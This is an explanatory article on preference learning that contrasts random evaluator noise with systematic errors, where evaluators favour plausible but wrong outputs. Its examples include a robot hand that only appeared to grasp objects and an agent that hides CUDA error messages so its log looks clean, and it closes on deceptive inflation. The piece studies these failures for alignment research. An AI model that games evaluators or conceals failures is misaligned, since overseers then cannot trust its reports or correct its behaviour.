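# Systematic evaluator error and random noise in preference learning

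## How comparisons become a reward, and two kinds of evaluator error

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write a formula for one, and it is a standard step in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. The judgements come from an evaluator, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, and evaluators make mistakes.

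One early mistake occurred in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind were training robots by showing evaluators pairs of short videos and asking which behaviour was better. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to show how human feedback can make a learned reward inaccurate.

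If an evaluator had instead watched a good grasp and pressed the wrong key, colleagues judging the same clips would have outvoted the mistake. They would probably not have outvoted the misjudged grasp, because they were all watching through the same camera. The standard statistical model of preference learning accounts for random mistakes like the wrong key press, but not for shared errors like the one the camera caused.

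### From pairs to a policy

The method behind the robot hand comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It starts with a policy, the rule by which a system picks its next action. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. An evaluator picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is excluded from the data. The recorded choice is called a comparison label. A neural network called the reward model then learns to give preferred clips higher scores, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards behaviour that scores highly. The new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons.

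For language models, the pair is two responses to the same prompt, and the policy is the language model itself. Developers can train the policy against the reward model, or they can leave it unchanged, sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Xu, Ye and colleagues explain in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) that direct preference optimisation merges the two training stages by fitting the policy directly to the labels, which leaves the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities.

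Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two responses is more accurate. A small number of comparisons can also guide a lot of training. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took one evaluator less than an hour, while the policy accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored nearly all of that experience without human review, so an evaluator's misreading can spread through the labels to behaviour that no evaluator saw.

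The true reward of a response is how good it is by the standard the evaluator would apply with full information and understanding. The learned reward is the score the fitted reward model gives it. Preference learning works to the extent that the two rewards rank responses in the same order.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, a developer has to assume something about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

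P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If β is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably choices follow differences in reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an evaluator who chooses completely at random when β is zero and always chooses the best option as β goes to infinity. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same choices. Most descriptions of reward models leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Researchers who study human behaviour call the same idea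 Boltzmann rationality and apply it to whole courses of action as well as choices between two things.

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the observed labels are most probable (maximum likelihood). Consider a single pair that evaluators have judged very many times, with a share p of them choosing a. If the fitted gap between a and b is d, the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

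and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the fit settles where σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)). Statisticians call this quantity the logit of p. A 70% share for a gives a fitted gap of 0.85, and a 90% share gives 2.2.

So the fit reproduces the vote shares, whether or not the majority was right. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version. If some set of scores can reproduce the evaluators' choice probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, the fit converges to the nearest Bradley–Terry model, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), averaged over the pairs in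 the data. In both cases, the data determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

The reassuring result about preference learning also requires that evaluators follow the formula with the true reward in it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues showing that, under this premise, the full set of choice probabilities determines the value of every course of action, up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. This holds because σ gives a different probability for each gap.

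In practice, a typical response appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. The reward model learns from features of the text, so a label on one pair also informs the scores of similar pairs. They prove that neural reward models still converge under certain smoothness conditions. The relevant vote share is therefore the share across pairs that the reward model represents as similar.

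### What the formula assumes about mistakes

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), an earlier and fuller version of the same work, explains where the randomness in the formula is supposed to come from. It assumes that every response has a definite value, and that an evaluator perceives this value plus a personal misjudgement, b, and picks whichever response seems better. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two misjudgements is drawn independently from one logistic distribution that is the same for all prompts and responses.

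This condition is strong because it makes the rate of mistakes depend only on the gap in true reward between the two responses. The rate falls from 27% at a gap of 1 to 2% at a gap of 4. A clumsy arithmetic slip and an invented citation in an otherwise elegant essay must therefore mislead evaluators equally often if they lower the true reward by the same amount. The error rate is also below half at any gap above zero, so evaluators choose the better response more often than not.

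The exact shape of the curve matters much less. Sun and colleagues (2025) assume only that the chance of a correct label rises with the gap, between 50% and 100%. They argue that this is enough because picking the best response requires the right order but not the right probabilities. But under this weaker assumption, the error rate still depends only on the gap, and the majority is still right.

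*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an everyday example in which people do not behave like this. Someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that takes the goal as known still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each detour as a separate random error, so the earlier detours don't change its prediction. But people have habits, and Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that the model fails when deviations are "not independent, but instead consistent over time".

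### Flips, close calls and correlated error

Wrong labels can arise in at least three ways, and the differences between them matter more than the overall error rate.

With uniform flips, every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the pair. Christiano and colleagues added a little of this to their model by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the modeled error rate never falls below 5%. They did this because people still make some mistakes however obvious the comparison is, whereas the plain formula lets the error rate fall to zero.

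With gap-dependent noise, evaluators make mistakes more often when the two responses are close in true reward, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated both uniform flips and gap-dependent noise, and called the gap-dependent kind more realistic. Both count as noise, meaning that for a given gap in true reward, the error does not depend on what the responses contain.

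Correlated error depends on some feature of the response. The feature of most concern is plausibility, which is how correct a response looks to the evaluator, whether or not it is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this error as "confidence bias" among common sources of preference-data error and gives the example of a fluent wrong answer that evaluators prefer. The error is systematic, meaning it skews judgments in a predictable direction, so collecting more labels does not shrink it.

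A formula from Xu and colleagues shows when wrong labels reverse a preference. Let p be the share of evaluators who would choose a if nothing went wrong, and let ε be the chance of a flip on that pair. The observed share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, flips move the observed share towards 50% but not past it. Above one half, the majority switches to the wrong response. If ε is the same everywhere, a reversal would require evaluators to be wrong more often than right across the whole dataset, which is unlikely if they take the job seriously. If ε varies with content, it can exceed one half on some pairs even when the overall error rate looks tolerable. Xu and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent of content "ungrounded", and their method for correcting flipped labels estimates ε for each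 pair.

Not every error that varies with content reaches this point. An error rate of 45% on polished answers is also correlated error, but it still leaves the correct answer ahead by 0.2, though that gap is much too small.

The derivation by Sun, Shen and Ton shows how correlated error enters the learned reward. Suppose all evaluators share part of their misjudgement, a bonus q that they give a response for looking right. The probability of choosing a becomes σ(r(a) − r(b) + q(a) − q(b)), and the fit converges to r + q, so the learned reward includes the whole bonus. The labels still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with r + q in place of r, so checking how well the model fits the labels would not reveal the error.

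Uniform flips fit the formula less well. Suppose responses a, b and c are in descending order of quality, every pair is compared equally often, and evaluators' labels are correct except for a 30% chance of being flipped. The better response then wins 70% of the time in every pair. No scores can reproduce this, because a 70% win rate requires a lead of 0.85, and two such leads put a ahead of c by 1.69, which implies 84%. The best fit instead separates neighbours by about 0.58, which predicts 64% for neighbours and 76% for a against c. These probabilities are all somewhat wrong but the ranking is right, so a good fit to the labels is poor evidence of a good reward.

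### The same error rate, two different rewards

Suppose two datasets pair correct answers with wrong ones, and 30% of the labels in each dataset favour the wrong answer. That rate is plausible for human labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated that 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, are unreliable.

In the random-flip dataset, every pair has a 30% chance of a wrong label. In the hidden-mistake dataset, 75% of pairs contain a wrong answer with a visible mistake, and evaluators get 10% of those labels wrong. The other 25% contain a polished answer whose mistake is hard to find, and evaluators get 90% of those wrong. The overall error rate is still 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%.

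The table gives the fitted gap in favour of the correct answer, with β set to 1, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for two amounts of data. These figures apply to a reward model that fits one gap to each kind of pair.

| Kind of pair | Wrong labels | Fitted gap | Interval with 100 labels | Interval with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-flip dataset, all pairs | 30% | +0.85 | +0.42 to +1.27 | +0.80 to +0.89 |
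| Hidden-mistake dataset, visible mistakes | 10% | +2.20 | +1.54 to +2.85 | +2.13 to +2.26 |
| Hidden-mistake dataset, hidden mistakes | 90% | −2.20 | −2.85 to −1.54 | −2.26 to −2.13 |

The random flips shrink the reward model's gap but don't change its ranking. The hidden mistakes produce a gap as large as the one for visible mistakes but in the opposite direction, so training a policy against this reward reinforces polished errors. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 makes the interval ten times narrower, but around the wrong value.

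Adding evaluators doesn't help either if they share the blind spot. Taking the majority of five independent judgements would cut the error rate from 30% to 16% in the random-flip dataset, but would raise it from 90% to 99% on the pairs with hidden mistakes.

Experiments support both points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels generated from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The reward models still followed the predicted scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that the noise just takes more samples to average out. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models that learn from weaker models' labels, compares the two kinds of error. It tests right-or-wrong classification instead of preferences, but the same logic applies. The researchers trained simple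 classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The weak supervisor was given only some of the features and the student was given all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It reproduced many of them and ended up little better than its supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

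### Whether the reward model can tell the pairs apart

The reward model learns gaps of +2.2 and −2.2 only if it can distinguish pairs with visible mistakes from pairs with hidden ones. If it can tell only which answer in each pair is correct, it has to fit a single gap to the whole dataset. Correct answers win 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the labels, so the fitted gap is +0.85 for every pair, the same as with random flips. This cruder model gives the better ranking because it scores the correct answer higher even when the mistake is hidden.

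Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this pooling in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Pooling gives the right ranking in the example only because visible mistakes are more common. If hidden mistakes made up more than half of the pairs, the wrong answers would win the pooled vote, and the reward model would prefer them everywhere.

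A student that cannot copy its teacher's mistakes can also correct them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives bounds on when this happens, on the condition that the student cannot fit the mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. This condition seems unlikely to hold when the teacher's mistake is to favor plausible answers. Polish is on the surface of a text, while correctness often takes knowledge to check, so a reward model seems more likely to notice polish and miss wrong answers than the reverse. A reward model that can detect polish but cannot check the answer will follow the labels on hidden-mistake pairs and learn a negative gap there too.

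The effect of making reward models more capable is less clear. In the main experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, which surprised the researchers. They still expected superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, so they tested an extreme case in which every prompt included the weak supervisor's answer and copying it took no skill. Students ordinarily closed about 20% of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with correct labels, but they closed only 0.2% when the prompt included the supervisor's answer.

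## The case for treating evaluator errors as noise

Developers have good reasons to treat evaluator errors as noise. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, and a noise model has only one or two parameters to set. It works with ordinary training software, and researchers can prove that it converges. Individual biases can also cancel across a large pool, much as accidental mistakes do, for example when some evaluators prefer long answers and others prefer short ones. A more detailed model of how people err would need assumptions about psychology, and those could be wrong too.

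Developers can also use the noise model to collect better labels. If mistakes depend only on the gap in true reward, evaluators make fewer of them on pairs with wider gaps. Sun and colleagues prove that pairing responses to different prompts, instead of two responses to the same prompt, widens the average gap. This pairing therefore raises the share of correct labels under fairly general conditions on the distribution of rewards.

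### A fixed chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues already modeled some evaluator errors as random noise in 2017. Their contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison, so some careless answers were inevitable. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which changes the predicted probability of choosing option a over option b from σ(d) to 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), where d is the difference between their fitted rewards.

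This small change protects the reward model from isolated slips. Suppose many labels have put a 6 points ahead of b, and an evaluator then favours b by pressing the wrong key. The plain formula gives this label a probability of 0.25%, and the slope of the loss is 0.998, close to the maximum for a single label, so the label pulls the gap down strongly. With the adjustment, the probability is about 5% and the slope is only 0.04, so the label barely changes the gap.

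The approach worked well in practice. On some tasks, human judgements even produced better policies than the task's built-in reward. The researchers suggest that people may have rewarded useful steps along the way.

### Absorbing bias by lowering β

Lowering β in a noise model treats every choice as less reliable, which can limit the damage from a bias even though the bias is not random. With comparisons alone and no limit on the size of rewards, lowering β would only stretch the scores. It matters when something else fixes the scale of the rewards, or when a system combines several kinds of feedback.

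Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a robot that moves around a grid of coloured squares. The reward depends on the colours, and the robot has to work out which of 1,000 candidate reward functions a person has in mind. It learns from comparisons, demonstrations of good routes, or the moment the person stops it.

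The researchers first gave a simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces. They measured how much true reward the robot lost by planning with the inferred function. When the simulated choices followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β did about as well as the correct one. When the person was very unreliable, it did much better than the usual default of 1.

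Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options that differ by 2 in reward. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of 12% if the assumed β is 1, but only 0.25% if it is 3, which is 48 times lower. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this penalty for a mistake grows exponentially with the assumed β, whereas if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the most probable explanations at any β. They therefore advise choosing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

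They then simulated biases that no value of β describes exactly. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moment of a route, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With demonstrations as feedback, fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias but not with optimism. Fitting β often still fell far short of modeling the bias exactly.

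The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards transferred poorly. For extreme myopia, a single β described the behaviour well, but nearly all the candidate reward functions explained it equally well, so the good fit did not help identify the true one.

The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference to comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The study therefore supports a lower β for people who struggle with the controls, but is weak evidence about people who misjudge which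 of two answers is better. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as rational up to some β.

### Undoing random flips

A more direct method corrects the loss for label flips. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half. They look for a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels.

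Let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss when a label favours a, and ℓ(−d) the loss when it favours b. Call the corrected losses L(a) and L(b). If the clean label favours a, the dataset shows a with probability 1 − ε and b with probability ε. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε)L(a) + εL(b) = ℓ(d)

and, by the same argument for a clean label that favours b,

(1 − ε)L(b) + εL(a) = ℓ(−d)

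Solving the two equations gives

L(a) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

and L(b) is the same with d and −d exchanged. For a pair in which a wins a share p of the observed labels, the average corrected loss is pL(a) + (1 − p)L(b), which simplifies to

qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d), where q = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

This is the ordinary loss with q in place of p, so the fitted d satisfies σ(d) = q. Suppose a would win 90% of clean labels and ε is 0.3. Then a wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of the observed labels, and the correction gives (0.66 − 0.3)/0.4 = 90%. For a single pair, the 2017 formula gives the same q with ε = 0.05, if p is between 5% and 95%.

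Label smoothing, an existing remedy, adds the term that the corrected loss subtracts, and it doesn't divide by 1 − 2ε. It therefore moves the observed vote share of 66% to 56% instead of recovering the clean share of 90%. This makes the reward model's predictions less confident.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with the correction takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

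Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers left out pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random. Direct preference optimisation reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the noisy ones. On the noisy labels, label smoothing lowered the reward to 0.83, while the corrected loss raised it to 0.99. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the scores on noisy labels were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss. These improvements are impressive, but the researchers had created exactly the errors that their formula assumes.

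### How much noise reward models tolerate

Even without a correction, reward models can learn from very noisy labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 labels, a third of them wrong, and explains mathematically why this did so little harm. It proves that the best achievable gain in true reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, until the limit on optimisation strength caps it. Bradley–Terry noise changes the constant in this guarantee but not the rate.

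In the proof, each response in a set is compared with every other and scored by its share of wins. Each score averages many independent labels, so the errors cancel. In the experiments with the smallest reward models, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak reward without noise and 95% with it. But a large reward model stood in for the human evaluators, so the errors were independent by design.

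In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied labels that record which of two responses is better and by how much, on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They replaced some of the labels with randomly drawn levels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced. Three of the seven levels favour the worse response, so replacing three quarters of the labels reverses about 32% of the preferences. A reward model can evidently still learn from labels with that rate of error when the errors are random.

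The same study also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves labels one level up or down with equal probability. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when the researchers shifted every label. Despite its name, this is random noise in the usual sense, because the shifts had no overall direction. It is also mild, because a move of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but not into the opposite preference. The result therefore does not show that reward models tolerate systematic error.

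*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) addresses error rates that vary from item to item. Its method, SelectiveRM, scores single responses instead of pairs. It compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar responses, using a language model's internal representation of the text to measure similarity. It then leaves the most inconsistent labels out of training. The share of labels left out is a setting that works best when close to the true error rate.

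In tests with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of the reward from 0.083 to 0.063 on one public dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. The researchers concede that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. That condition can fail when mistakes are hidden. If evaluators give high marks to nearly every polished wrong answer of a certain kind, the labels from the few who notice the mistake look like outliers, and the method is liable to discard them.

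### When most of the labels are wrong

The successes so far involve errors that usually leave the better response with a majority of the labels. In the earlier example with hidden mistakes, only 10% of the labels on some pairs favor the correct answer, and noise models cannot correct the labels on those pairs.

If both possible labels on a pair have the same β, the slope of the loss at a gap of zero is β(½ − p). A positive β changes the size of this slope but not its sign, so the fit always ends up on the side the majority chose. Lowering β can at most weaken the pair's influence, or remove it if β is zero.

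The flip correction does worse. With ε set to 0.3, the overall error rate in the example, it turns the 10% into

(0.1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.5

which is an impossible probability. The slope of the corrected loss, σ(d) − q, becomes σ(d) + 0.5. This never falls below 0.5, so training keeps pushing towards the wrong answer, whereas the uncorrected fit would have stopped at −2.2. Pairs with visible mistakes, where the correct answer wins 90% of the labels, come out at 1.5, which is equally impossible. Yet the average over the whole dataset is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1, as if the correction had removed every error.

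In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. This might lead to a smaller ε, but it can't detect that the majority is wrong if the held-out labels come from the same evaluators.

The table shows the fitted gap in favour of the correct answer under each treatment, for a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of pair.

| Treatment | Visible mistakes (90% of labels correct) | Hidden mistakes (10% of labels correct) |
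|---|---|---|
| Standard fit, β = 1 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| 10% chance of a random answer | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.3 everywhere | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.1 for visible and 0.9 for hidden mistakes | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |

One solution, shown in the last row, is to set ε to 0.9. The formula then gives (0.1 − 0.9)/(1 − 1.8) = 1, so the correct answer wins. The method of Xu and colleagues, which estimates a flip rate for each pair, could in principle produce such an estimate. But a 10% vote share could mean either that evaluators are usually fooled or that they really do prefer the other answer, so showing that ε is above one half requires evidence besides the vote share.

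### Letting β depend on the label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get that extra information from a language model acting as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the evaluator's choice, and the method sets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half and k controls how sharply it drops. Because β always lies between 0 and 1, the method never reverses an individual label. It can still overturn a majority, because D depends on which response the evaluator chose. Two evaluators who disagree about the same pair can therefore receive different values of β.

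Suppose correct labels on a pair get a value β₁ and wrong ones get β₂. The correct answer comes out ahead if pβ₁ is greater than (1 − p)β₂. When wrong labels outnumber correct ones by three to one, β₁ must be more than three times β₂, and in the hidden-mistake example it must be more than nine times β₂. If every evaluator makes the same mistake, there are no correct labels to favour, so no choice of β helps.

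The researchers tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 decision problems covering 29 cognitive biases. They simulated evaluators who chose the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a reward model and a language model on the labels. The resulting system gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, accuracy fell to about 1.7%. Choosing β at random for each question was no better. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one, the method was still correct 53.5% of the time.

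These results depend on how accurate the judge is. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to identify the biases on which the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They also tuned k and θ on problems with known answers. The method improved on a fixed β by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was below 55%.

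A judge that can pick out the biased answer could also label the pairs itself. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random values of β, which leaves open how much of the gain comes from adjusting β and how much from the judge's knowledge. Textbook biases are also a favourable test, since a language model's training data probably included descriptions of them. For the method to work on the hidden-mistake pairs, the judge would have to find errors that most evaluators miss.

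## The case for modelling what evaluators see and believe

An evaluator who approves of the wrong behaviour may still be judging sensibly, given what they believe. The people who approved of OpenAI's robot hand wanted it to grasp the object, and from the camera's position it seemed to do so, though it was only hovering in front of the object. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. A learner with information about how the scene looked could then infer that grasping is good, rather than hovering.

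To account for what evaluators see and believe, the learner needs a belief model, which is a formal description of what the evaluator thinks happened, given what they saw. A noise model can't detect pairs that most evaluators get wrong, because vote shares alone don't reveal them. A belief model adds evidence about what the evaluator saw, such as where the camera stood or which part of a log they read. It keeps every label but treats it as a judgement of what the evaluator believed happened rather than what actually happened, so it could work even when every evaluator makes the same mistake.

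### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Researchers first developed this idea for people's own choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argued that treating systematic mistakes as random leads to wrong conclusions about what people value. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit will appear to want to smoke.

Their program analyses the route a simulated person walks around a small grid of restaurants. It compares many possible descriptions of this person. Each description specifies how much the person likes each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how heavily they discount later rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations and how random their choices are. The program calculates how probable the observed route would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to find which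 descriptions are most likely.

The same behaviour can support different conclusions about a person's values, depending on what the person believes. In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. This could be a random error, an attempt to avoid a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or an attempt to get noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. If they were confident that the shop was open, the route suggests that they like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles.

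In another example, the person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. When the program doesn't allow for temptation, it infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is modest support. It shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, since the simulated walker had no real preferences to check them against.

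In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied mistaken beliefs about what actions do. They assumed that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. They first observed someone performing tasks with known goals, and found the imagined physics that would make the person's actions most probable. They then used this physics to infer what the person wanted in a new task.

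Knowing the person's goals matters because many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions. A single known task isn't enough, since the person might believe that every button leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules this out. In a simulated grid world, a standard method failed to learn the rewards of a user with mistaken beliefs when it assumed those beliefs were correct, but succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

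Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they imagined the game as slower than it was. Software then replaced each action with the one that would best produce the effect the player seemed to expect. With this assistance, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the inferred beliefs were at least partly right, although the assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30%, which may have helped by itself.

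### States, observations and the belief matrix

In preference learning, evaluators judge what an AI system did, so the important beliefs are about the system's behaviour. Lang and colleagues restated the reassuring theorem for evaluators who see all of that behaviour, and also worked out what happens when evaluators see only part of it.

In their model, a state is the complete situation at one moment, including anything hidden from the evaluator. A system's behaviour produces a sequence of states, s. Each state has a true reward, and the sum of these rewards over the sequence is the return, G(s). The system has access to the states, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o, such as the lines of a log. Different state sequences can produce the same observations.

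The evaluator therefore has to guess what happened. B(s | o) is the probability they give to the state sequence s after seeing the observation sequence o. These probabilities can come from careful reasoning or from wishful thinking, because the theory requires only that they add up to 1 for each o. Together they form the belief matrix, B, which has a row for each o and a column for each s.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. If it tries, it can leave error messages on or add a command that discards them. The evaluator sees only the log. The relevant part of the belief matrix is below, where p_hide is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log has no message about CUDA.

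| Log after the driver installation | Agent stopped | CUDA failed, error hidden | CUDA failed, error logged | CUDA installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further message | 1 − p_hide | p_hide | 0 | 0 |
| Error message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Success message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To judge a log, the evaluator multiplies the return of each possible state sequence by its probability and adds up the results. For all logs at once, this is the matrix product BG, with G written as a column of returns. The evaluator then chooses between two logs with probability

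P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[(BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with believed return in place of true return. Researchers call such choices Boltzmann-rational in believed return. Random errors come from σ and β, and systematic errors come from B.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) why the model needs both observations and noise. The observations limit what the evaluator can take into account, and the noise shows how strongly they prefer one option. Emmons agreed that assuming this exact noise formula is generous to preference learning, because the formula reveals the precise size of every preference. The failures in the paper occur despite this advantage.

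### Why the learner recovers the wrong return

Suppose the learner doesn't know that the evaluator's view is limited. It sees that evaluators prefer s to s′ with some probability P, and it assumes that

P = σ(β[G̃(s) − G̃(s′)])

where G̃ is the return it is trying to learn. To find the difference in returns, it takes the logit of P and divides by β. But the evaluator chose between the observations of s and s′, written O(s) and O(s′), using believed returns. The calculation therefore gives

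G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = (BG)(O(s)) − (BG)(O(s′))

The learner recovers (BG)(O(s)) up to a constant by holding s′ fixed and varying s. This quantity, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs(s), is the observed return, or how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

The same structure appeared in the earlier formula r + q, where evaluators gave a response a bonus q for looking right. Here the bonus is G_obs(s) − G(s), and the belief matrix explains where it comes from. More labels only make the estimate of G_obs more precise. The labels also fit the assumed formula perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal that the return is wrong.

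This derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state sequence always produces the same observations. If the observations are random, P is an average over several possible views. The logit of an average generally differs from the average of the logits, so the calculation no longer gives G_obs.

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π and J_obs(π) its average observed return. Developers want the policy with the highest J, but standard training with unlimited data favours the one with the highest J_obs. The same argument applies to direct preference optimisation.

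### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong about a state sequence in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

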